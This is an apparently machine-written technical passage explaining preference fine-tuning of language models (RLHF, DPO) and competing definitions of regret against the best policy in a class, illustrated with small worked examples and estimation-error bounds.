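# Learning a policy from reward-model preference labels: regret against the best policy in the class

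## Prompts, sampled responses, reward labels and policies

Preference fine-tuning starts with a language model that can already predict text and usually follow instructions. Trainers adjust its parameters so that it produces more of the responses that people, or a program standing in for them, prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model using the reward model's ratings of its samples. Developers combine this with other training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference data matter most where no such check exists, as with tone or helpfulness.

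Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an early version of the method to train a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue passages of fiction in a chosen style. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The model is small by present standards, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still uses nearly the same mathematical setup.

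### Policies and their value

A prompt x is the text that the model receives. It can be a single question, or, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, the whole history of a conversation. A response y is the text that comes back, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model produces one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

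π(y|x) = π(y₀|x) · π(y₁|x, y₀) · π(y₂|x, y₀, y₁) · …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The policy π is the rule that gives every response its probability. A language model with parameters θ has the policy π_θ, and the policy class is the set of policies π_θ for all permitted values of θ. Freezing most of the network and training only a small part of it makes the class smaller. Training starts from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model after instruction tuning.

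A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each response. The value of a policy is the average reward of its responses, over prompts from some distribution and over the model's own random sampling:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x from the prompt distribution and y from π_θ(·|x).

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, a plain one with reward 0 and a helpful one with reward 1. If the reference policy gives the helpful response 20% of the time, its value is 0.2.

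Here r can be the true reward r\* or a reward model. The true reward represents what the trainers want, and usually nobody can observe it. A reward model is a network that scores responses in place of human judgement. A policy can have different values under the two.

### Why a whole response can count as one action

Reinforcement learning usually concerns sequences of decisions. An agent in some state takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives rewards along the way. Text generation fits this pattern (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

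When a response is generated token by token, the next state is the old state with the new token added, so the environment contributes no randomness. The reward is zero at every step until the token that ends the response, which receives all of r(x, y). The token-level rewards therefore sum to r(x, y), and the definition of value doesn't depend on how the response was assembled. The intermediate steps can be dropped, as *Back to Basics* (2024) argues, leaving only the prompt and the finished response.

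The remaining problem is a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a context, takes one action, collects one reward and stops. The prompt is the context and the response is the action. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an ordinary sequential decision problem with a horizon of one step. Theoretical work such as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) starts from this version. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), its main attraction is that the learner has no unknown environment to explore.

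This simplification makes the set of actions enormous. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. It also leaves one number as feedback for the entire text, with no indication of which sentence earned it. Finally, it assumes that nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens. If a user interrupted or a search tool returned a result halfway through, the next state would no longer be determined by the model's choice alone.

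### From rewards to preferences

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on text. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in early experiments and asked for comparisons instead. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt won, and some assumption then has to connect such labels to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

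The function σ is the logistic function. If the first response has a reward 1 higher than the second, the labeller prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula can be read as describing a labeller who perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response that looks better. The logistic curve results when the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed. Other error distributions give other curves. Any function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability is called a link function.

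The formula depends only on the difference in rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same labels as rewards of 1 and 0, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Even adding a different amount c(x) to the rewards for each prompt x leaves the predicted labels unchanged. This does little harm because, as Chen and colleagues show, such a shift changes the value of every policy by the same average amount, so the gap in value between any two policies stays the same.

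The model is still a substantial assumption. It implies, for instance, that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites many experiments in which human choices break that rule.

### Four kinds of training signal

At least four different signals are called "preference data" or are closely related to it, and papers on preference learning often don't distinguish between them. The table shows what each would record for a pair of responses that a reward model scores at 2 and 1.

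| Signal | Source | What the data contain for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A person reads both responses | One choice, with an unknown chance of going either way |
| Sampled comparisons | A random draw from the reward model's Bradley–Terry probability | The first response wins about 73% of draws |
| Higher-score comparisons | A fixed rule applied to the reward model's scores | The first response wins every time |
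| Raw scores | The reward model itself | The numbers 2 and 1 |

No formula fully describes the noise in human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses, to get more out of the time spent reading each prompt. On sentiment and one of the summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would give 25%.

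In one experiment, Ye and colleagues took the openings of 25,000 film reviews as prompts, had a model write two continuations of each, and scored both with an existing sentiment classifier. They then drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the preference model is correct by construction. Because the true reward is known, they could also measure the final policy's expected reward directly, on another 25,000 prompts.

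Ziegler and colleagues, for example, replaced their human labellers with a mock one that always chose the continuation a sentiment classifier scored highest. Between 20,000 and 60,000 of these simulated choices were enough to train a policy nearly as good as one trained directly on the classifier's raw scores.

The signals differ in how much information they give about the size of a reward gap. A higher-score label is the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. A single sampled label gives little more information, but the gap can be estimated from many of them. For example, a response that wins 73% of the time has an advantage of about 1, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Raw scores give the gap directly. A loss function that suits one signal can therefore lead to a different policy when applied to another.

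### The two-stage route

The older way to learn from comparisons first fits a reward model r_φ, with parameters φ of its own. The data are n triples (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. The trainer chooses φ to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimizing

L(φ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ).

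If the reward model gives both responses in a pair the same score, the pair contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

In the second stage the trainer optimizes the policy against this reward model, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy behind:

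J_β(θ) = E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β E[ KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π_θ. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets how much additional expected reward is needed to offset a given divergence. Chen and colleagues use "value" to mean expected reward minus the weighted KL penalty, while Han and Hu use it to mean expected reward alone.

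One reason for the penalty is that a reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, so its scores become unreliable on very different text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the responses varied, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, treat the penalized objective as a surrogate for maximizing the true reward, with the penalty included because the reward model makes mistakes.

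During optimization, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of those that scored well. Tajwar and colleagues point out that these responses add no new human judgement, since all the scores come from a model trained on the original comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new human labels during training. This made little difference for style, but in one summarization task labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time.

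### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution if the policy may be any probability distribution at all. The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, takes a few lines. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

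−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective for this prompt now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and the objective for any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π ‖ π\*).

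The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example with two responses, the reference probabilities were 0.8 for the plain response (reward 0) and 0.2 for the helpful one (reward 1). With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2e ≈ 0.54, which sum to Z ≈ 1.34, and dividing by Z gives new probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. With β = 0.25, the probability of the helpful response rises to about 0.93. A policy that always gives the helpful response would get the full reward of 1, but at β = 1 its penalty would be log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, for a total of −0.61, compared with 0.2 for the reference policy.

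For a real language model the formula is no recipe for generating text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a use for the formula by reading it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between the rewards of responses. The remaining term, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the implicit reward of a policy π_θ. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of the best policy are about 0.70 and −0.30. Both are lower than the original rewards of 1 and 0 by log Z ≈ 0.30, so their difference is still 1.

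Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the loss from the first stage of the older route and fits the policy itself:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Training uses no separate reward model and does not require the policy to generate new responses. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with a weight of β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order therefore get more weight. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight β/2.

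DPO accepts any of the three kinds of comparison, but raw scores must first be turned into winners and losers. The closed form in its derivation assumes an unrestricted choice of policy, whereas training can only search among the policies π_θ in the class, which may not include π\*.

### What an estimator is

An estimator is a rule that takes the labelled sample and returns a parameter θ̂. The estimator that Ye and colleagues define returns the parameter that minimizes the average loss over n labelled comparisons, and DPO has this form. The two-stage route is also an estimator, but it first fits the reward model's parameters, φ̂, and then uses them to compute θ̂.

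The definition distinguishes the rule from the parameter θ̂ it returns. Two rules can return different parameters from the same labels. For any one rule, θ̂ is random because it depends on the sampled prompts, responses and labels. The policy π_θ̂ can have a lower value than the best policy in the class.

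## How regret against the best parameter is defined

The value J(θ̂) of a learned policy means little by itself, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary and some prompts allow no good answer. Regret compares it with the best value that the same model could have reached:

in-class regret of θ̂ = max_θ J(θ) − J(θ̂).

The maximum is taken over the set Θ of permitted parameter values, and J uses the true reward r\*. A parameter that reaches the maximum is a best in-class parameter, θ\*, so the regret equals J(θ\*) − J(θ̂). The regret is never negative, and it is zero when θ̂ does as well as any parameter in Θ. It is random because θ̂ is random, and theorems usually bound its average over samples.

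### A model with one parameter

Take one prompt with three possible responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, and it gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its value is

J(θ) = (e^θ + 2e^(−θ)) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

| θ | Probabilities of the three responses | Value | In-class regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0 |
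| −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The value decreases steadily from θ = −1 to θ = 1, so θ\* is −1. An estimator that returns 0.5 has a regret of 0.54. If the model started from the uniform policy at θ = 0, which has a value of 1.00, training also lowered its value.

### Two parts of the shortfall

The best policy of any kind always gives the second response and has value 2. This model can't do that. Lowering θ favours the second response over the first, but the limit of −1 stops it early, and the worthless third response keeps 24% of the probability. The total shortfall of θ̂ therefore splits in two:

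2 − J(θ̂) = [2 − J(θ\*)] + [J(θ\*) − J(θ̂)].

For θ̂ = 0.5 this is 1.12 = 0.58 + 0.54. The first term, 0.58, is the approximation gap, which comes from the policy class and can't be reduced by more labels or a better loss function. The second term, 0.54, is the in-class regret, which depends on the data and the estimator.

The split between regret and approximation gap changes with the class, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the trainer only allows θ between 0 and 1. The best parameter is now 0, with value 1.00, so the regret of θ̂ = 0.5 drops from 0.54 to 0.12 while the approximation gap grows from 0.58 to 1.00. The responses are exactly as bad as before. A small regret therefore means something different in a small model than in a large one, and the two shouldn't be compared without their approximation gaps.

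For a real language model nobody knows J(θ\*), since finding it would mean solving the training problem using the true reward. Experiments can still compare two estimators on the same class, because J(θ\*) cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between their values. Separating regret from the approximation gap is harder. In the film-review simulation of Ye and colleagues, the best policy reached an expected reward of about 0.95 out of a possible 1. The 0.05 shortfall is the sum of regret and the approximation gap, and the experiment gives no way to tell how much comes from each.

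### Which policy serves as the benchmark

Published definitions differ mainly in the policy they compare with. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the definition above. They study an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They measure the maximum expected reward over θ minus the expected reward of the final policy. They call this difference the suboptimality gap and reserve "regret" for a sum over all the intermediate policies. The gap leaves out the intermediate policies because only the final policy is put into use.

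Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, also measure regret against the best policy in a given class. Their policies choose which of several language models should answer a prompt, and the value of a policy is the average score of the models it picks. The scores come from preferences. When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, no set of scores reproduces the true preference probabilities, so Roy and colleagues define regret using the scores whose Bradley–Terry probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence.

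Measuring regret against the best parameter keeps it well defined, but it may not reflect people's preferences. Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. By symmetry, the scores that come closest to matching these preferences are equal for A, B and C, so every policy has zero regret even though people have a clear preference within each pair.

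*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses total preference instead of scores when Bradley–Terry fails. A policy's total preference is the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy. The performance gap is the highest total preference in the class minus that of the learned policy. This measure still distinguishes between policies in the cycle of A, B and C. If the reference policy always answers B, then always answering A has a total preference of 0.7 and always answering C has 0.3. But the ranking depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy always answered C, then always answering B would rank highest.

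In the three-response example with Bradley–Terry labels and a uniform reference policy, total preference is 0.5 + 0.204 (J − 1). It ranks policies exactly as value does because the rewards are evenly spaced. With unevenly spaced rewards, the two rankings can differ. If the rewards are 1, 10 and 0 and the reference is still uniform, a policy that always gives the response worth 1 has value 1 and total preference 0.41. A policy that gives the response worth 10 with probability 0.15 and the response worth 0 otherwise has a higher value, 1.5, but a lower total preference, 0.34. This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward differences, so beating a response by 10 adds little more to total preference than beating it by 3.

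Xu and colleagues point out that under Bradley–Terry the same policy maximizes both measures. This holds when any policy is allowed, because always giving the highest-reward response maximizes both. Within a restricted class, the best policy for one measure may not be the best for the other, as the example shows.

When Bradley–Terry does hold, Xu and colleagues switch to the reward gap J(π\*) − J(π̂), where π\* is the best policy of any kind. They assume that the class contains π\* (realizability), which makes the approximation gap zero. Exact realizability is a demanding assumption because π\* puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, while a language model with finite parameters gives every response some probability. Realizability can hold approximately for a large model, but it clearly fails in the three-response example.

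### The best parameter and the fitted parameter

Training on preference labels minimizes a loss instead of maximizing J. With unlimited data, the learned parameter approaches the pseudo-true parameter θ̄, which has the lowest expected loss. The definitions don't guarantee that θ̄ equals θ\*. In the example, DPO with β = 2 and a uniform reference policy has θ̄ = 0.5 if every labelled pair compares the first response with the third.

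*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem for three estimators that do not fix the link function in advance. If the class does not contain the target policy, each estimator should approach the policy that fits the preferences best by its own objective, which may not be the policy in the class closest to the target. Closing this gap would require what the paper calls calibration, meaning that a policy's fit worsens roughly in proportion to its distance from the target. The paper's theorems do not cover the misspecified case.

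The distinction matters most for the definition that Ye and colleagues use. They write R(θ) = J\* − J(θ), where J\* is the expected reward of the optimal policy, with no restriction to the class. Their expression for the average of R(θ̂) starts with the fixed term R(θ̄), followed by terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. If the model is misspecified, the fixed term survives however many labels there are. It has two sources:

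R(θ̄) = [J\* − J(θ\*)] + [J(θ\*) − J(θ̄)].

The first part of the fixed term is the approximation gap, and the second is the in-class regret that remains with unlimited data because minimizing the loss selects the wrong member of the class. With θ̄ = 0.5 and J\* = 2, the fixed term is 1.12, of which 0.54 would disappear under a loss that led to θ\*. Ye and colleagues compare two estimators that share the same θ̄ and therefore the same fixed term, so they can rank the estimators without splitting it. A reader who wants to know whether a different loss would help needs the two parts separately.

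### Counting the KL penalty

When a paper counts the KL penalty as part of the value, regret is the highest penalized value minus the learned policy's penalized value. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes this as the standard definition in theoretical work on penalized objectives.

With β = 2 and a uniform reference policy, the penalty moves the best θ in the example from −1 to about −0.33. At θ = −1, the expected reward is 1.42 and the penalty is 0.53, which leaves 0.89. At θ = −0.33, the expected reward is only 1.13, but the penalty is 0.07, which leaves 1.06. So θ = −1 has no regret under the plain definition and 0.17 under the penalized one, while θ = −0.33 has 0.29 under the plain definition and none under the penalized one. A theorem about one kind of regret therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

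The best unrestricted policy, π\*, changes too. By the exponential formula, it gives the three responses probabilities of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19, and its penalized value is 1.16. Kang (2026) reports in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that Wu and colleagues (2025) measured regret against this kind of optimum. As the derivation of the formula showed, a policy π falls short of this optimum by β KL(π ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. For θ = 0.5 the shortfall is 0.44. The best policy in a restricted class is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from π\*, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, β times this smallest divergence is 0.11, which is the approximation gap under the penalty. The remaining 0.33 is the in-class regret of θ = 0.5.

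*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses a hybrid definition that compares a policy with the penalized optimum but counts only the unpenalized cost, on the ground that users care about nothing else. The definition of Ye and colleagues seems to need a similar reading when applied to DPO. They state that R(θ̄) is zero when the model is correctly specified. But under DPO, a correctly specified model converges to the penalized optimum, which still gives some probability to poor responses. Its shortfall is zero only if J\* means the expected reward of that same policy. Hybrid regret can be negative. In the example, the penalized optimum has an expected reward of 1.32, and the expected reward at θ = −1 is 0.10 higher, so the regret there is −0.10.

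Kang proposes a further measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. It suits a reward model that will later be used to pick the best of several candidates, where the exact probabilities of the other responses don't matter. In the example, any θ below zero ranks the second response first and has a temperature-zero regret of 0. This includes θ = −0.01, although that policy is almost uniform and its value is barely above 1.00. Kang assumes that the fitted class contains the true reward, so the analysis does not cover misspecification.

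The next table applies these measures to the same policy, θ = 0.5. The penalized rows use β = 2, and any reference policy is uniform.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In-class regret (Zhou and colleagues) | Best θ in the class | 0.54 |
| Gap in total preference (Xu and colleagues) | Highest total preference in the class | 0.11 |
| Total shortfall in reward (Xu and colleagues under Bradley–Terry; Ye and colleagues if J\* = 2) | Best policy of any kind | 1.12 |
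| Penalized in-class regret | Best θ under the penalty | 0.33 |
| Penalized regret (Wu and colleagues) | Best policy of any kind under the penalty | 0.44 |
| Temperature-zero regret (Kang) | Response with the highest reward | 1.00 |

### Adding up regret over training rounds

Some training runs collect new preference labels as they go. The learner uses policy π₁ in the first round, receives feedback, moves to π₂, and so on for T rounds. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls of all T policies. If θ is 0.5, 0 and −1 in three successive rounds, the shortfalls are 0.54, 0.42 and 0, so the cumulative regret is 0.96, while the regret of the final policy is zero.

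*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) sums penalized shortfalls in this way against the best policy of any kind. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "preference regret" over T rounds, which earlier work adopted to avoid bounds that grow exponentially with the largest possible reward. How fast these sums grow with T depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty.

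Cumulative regret is the right measure when real users receive the responses during training, since each bad response affects them. When developers train a model in private and then release it, only the final policy matters, as Zhou and colleagues argue. Roy and colleagues also focus on the final policy, because in their setting the comparisons are an experiment and the recommendation comes afterwards. The two measures can favour different behaviour, because trying doubtful responses early raises cumulative regret but may produce the labels that a good final policy needs.

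### When no single best parameter exists

The maximum in the definition may not exist. Without the limits on θ in the example, the value rises towards 2 as θ goes to minus infinity, but no finite θ reaches it. One remedy is to replace the maximum with the supremum, the smallest number that no policy in the class exceeds in value, as Xu and colleagues do for total preference. Regret is then still defined, but it is positive for every parameter if none reaches the supremum. Another remedy is to assume that Θ is closed and bounded, which guarantees a maximum if J is continuous. Zhou and colleagues assume this in their analysis of long training runs.

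Dymetman notes that the reward itself may also have no maximum when there are infinitely many responses. If a response of n tokens earned a reward of 1 − 1/n, a longer response would always earn more, so no policy of any kind would be optimal.

More often, more than one parameter is optimal. Large networks have many settings that produce the same policy; for instance, adding the same number to the scores of all possible next tokens changes none of their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two parameters and J(θ₁, θ₂) = −θ₁², where every point with θ₁ = 0 is optimal. An estimator might keep moving along that line without converging to a single point. They therefore define Θ\* as the set of all maximizers and call an estimator consistent if its distance to the nearest member goes to zero. The definition of regret does not need to change, because J is the same everywhere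 in Θ\*.

Different best parameters can also produce different policies. If the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one, every policy that gives only valid responses has value 1. Dymetman stresses that these include a policy that always repeats one valid response and a policy that varies among thousands. When the policy can be any distribution, the KL penalty breaks the tie. As β goes to zero, the penalized optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its invalid responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Of all distributions that give only valid responses, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

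### No regret and a poor policy

A restricted class may not contain the filtered model, and then the tie can break the other way. Dymetman shows this with a model small enough for exact calculation. Each response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The reference policy produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The third token cannot depend directly on the first, so the trained policy cannot represent the filtered model.

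Dymetman then maximized the penalized value by gradient ascent for a range of β. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the three sequences that repeat a single token. A bigram model can produce these reliably by copying the previous token. The policy put 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1, and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences that the trained policy rarely produces.

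Under the plain definition, this last policy has a value close to 1, the highest possible, so its in-class regret and the approximation gap are both close to zero. The policy gives the same answer every time, but expected reward does not penalize this, so a regret defined from expected reward does not either.

This outcome does no harm to a user who wants one correct answer, but it does a great deal of harm to someone who samples many answers in the hope that one solves a hard problem. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on checked answers raised success on a single try but lowered it over many tries, sometimes below that of the untrained model. The alternatives within the bigram class also have drawbacks. Dymetman computed the bigram policy with the smallest KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy, and only about 39% of its responses were valid, hardly more than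 for the reference.

The restricted class is also not the only cause of collapse, since a larger model that could represent the filtered model collapsed too when β was small and gradient ascent started from the reference policy. Dymetman offers the general link between misspecification and collapse as a qualitative prediction, without proof. The 27 sequences do establish that a policy can have regret near zero and almost no variety.

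### Regret as a model of human preference

The word "regret" has another meaning in work on preference learning, where it describes how people arrive at their labels. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider people who compare two short segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people favour the segment that collects more reward. The alternative assumes that they favour the one that departs less from optimal behaviour. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a segment is

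V\*(start) − [reward collected + V\*(end)],

where V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from state s onwards. The probability of preferring the first segment is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's.

In one of their illustrations, every step gives a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so each segment's total reward is −2. One segment follows an optimal route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The usual model predicts that people's choices will split evenly, but the regret model predicts that people will nearly always choose the optimal route.

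The two models agree for complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues state that this happens when outcomes are certain, both segments start in the same state, and both run to the end of the task. V\*(start) then cancels and V\*(end) is zero, which leaves the difference in rewards. In the three-response example, the individual regrets of 1, 0 and 2 give the same preference probabilities as the rewards of 1, 2 and 0.

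The models differ when people judge unfinished text. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to partial chains of reasoning, where a judge may prefer a step because of where it seems to lead. Their training loss scores each step by its negative regret, and they note that they use the term differently from online learning. Their regret is defined for a step in a text and helps explain a label, whereas in-class regret is defined for a trained policy. The definition of in-class regret is the same whichever model of human preference produced the training loss.

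## How estimation error becomes regret

Every estimator works from a finite sample, so there is some error in the policy values it compares or the parameter it returns. Two general arguments relate this error to regret. The first bounds regret by the largest error in the estimated policy values. The second calculates regret from the spread of θ̂ around the best parameter, and gives a much smaller figure when its conditions hold.

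### Twice the largest error

Suppose a trainer has an estimate Ĵ(θ) of the value of every policy in the class and picks the θ̂ that maximizes it. In the two-stage route, Ĵ(θ) is the average score that the fitted reward model gives to responses from π_θ. Let ε be the largest error, meaning the maximum of |Ĵ(θ) − J(θ)| over the class. Then:

1. J(θ\*) ≤ Ĵ(θ\*) + ε, because the estimate errs by at most ε at θ\*.
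2. Ĵ(θ\*) ≤ Ĵ(θ̂), because θ̂ maximizes the estimate.
3. Ĵ(θ̂) ≤ J(θ̂) + ε, because the estimate errs by at most ε at θ̂.

Together these give J(θ\*) − J(θ̂) ≤ 2ε, so the regret is at most twice the largest error.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. If two policies have values 1.0 and 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9 for both, each error is 0.1, and a trainer who breaks the tie the wrong way has a regret of 0.2. But the bound can also be far larger than the actual regret. If the estimate is too high by 5 for every policy, then ε = 5, but maximizing the estimate still picks the best policy, because only differences in error between policies can change which one is picked. A KL penalty appears in both the true and the estimated objective, so it cancels from the error, and the three lines also bound penalized regret.

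Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, use the same inequality to choose between learning algorithms. They add the corollary that if the best option beats every other by more than 2ε, choosing by the estimate is certain to select it and the regret is zero.

The argument requires θ̂ to maximize Ĵ, an estimate of J. If the optimizer stops at a point where Ĵ is δ below its maximum, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. DPO instead minimizes a classification loss, so the three lines bound how far the expected loss at θ̂ exceeds its minimum. Getting from excess loss to lost reward takes a separate argument.

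### How the largest error grows with the class

For a single policy chosen in advance, an average over n independent samples has an error of order 1/√n. But θ̂ is chosen using the data, and maximization favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. The bound therefore has to use the largest error over the whole class.

With M policies the price of searching is easy to compute. Suppose Ĵ(θ) averages n independent terms between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded terms, says that the estimate for one policy is off by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). The chance that any of the M estimates is off by more than t is at most M times that. Setting this to δ and solving for t gives

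ε ≤ √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for one policy, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million, which is about twice the bound for one.

A class with a continuous parameter has infinitely many policies, so we count only those that make different decisions on the data. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. The class of rules "treat anyone whose score is above c" has v = 1, because no choice of c treats the lower-scoring of two people but not the higher-scoring one.

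On n points, a class of dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v different patterns. For v = 10 and n = 10,000 that is about 10³⁴, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable ones. Putting this number in place of M gives an error of order √(v log(n/v)/n), a step that *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) also uses. A finer count, which treats policies as the same if they agree on nearly all points, removes the logarithm and leaves

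regret of order √(v/n).

Quadrupling the sample halves this bound, and quadrupling v doubles it. A larger class raises the bound but has a smaller approximation gap, so the total shortfall is often lowest at an intermediate size. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) proposes estimating that size from the data by penalizing complexity. One version uses part of the sample to fit the best policy in each of several nested classes, and the rest to choose among those policies.

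### The ancestry in policy learning

These arguments came to preference learning from research on who should receive job training or medical treatment. According to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Charles Manski started the econometric branch of this research in 2004 by judging treatment rules by their worst-case regret. A person's characteristics correspond to the prompt, the treatment to the response, and the person's later outcome to the reward.

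Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, restrict the rules to a class of finite VC dimension and measure regret against the best rule in that class. Their data come from an experiment in which the probability of each treatment is known. To score a candidate rule, their method takes everyone whose actual treatment matches the rule's choice and divides each outcome by the probability of that treatment, so a person who had a one-in-four chance of the treatment counts four times. The sum of these weighted outcomes, divided by the size of the full sample, is an unbiased estimate of the rule's value. The method picks the rule with the highest estimate.

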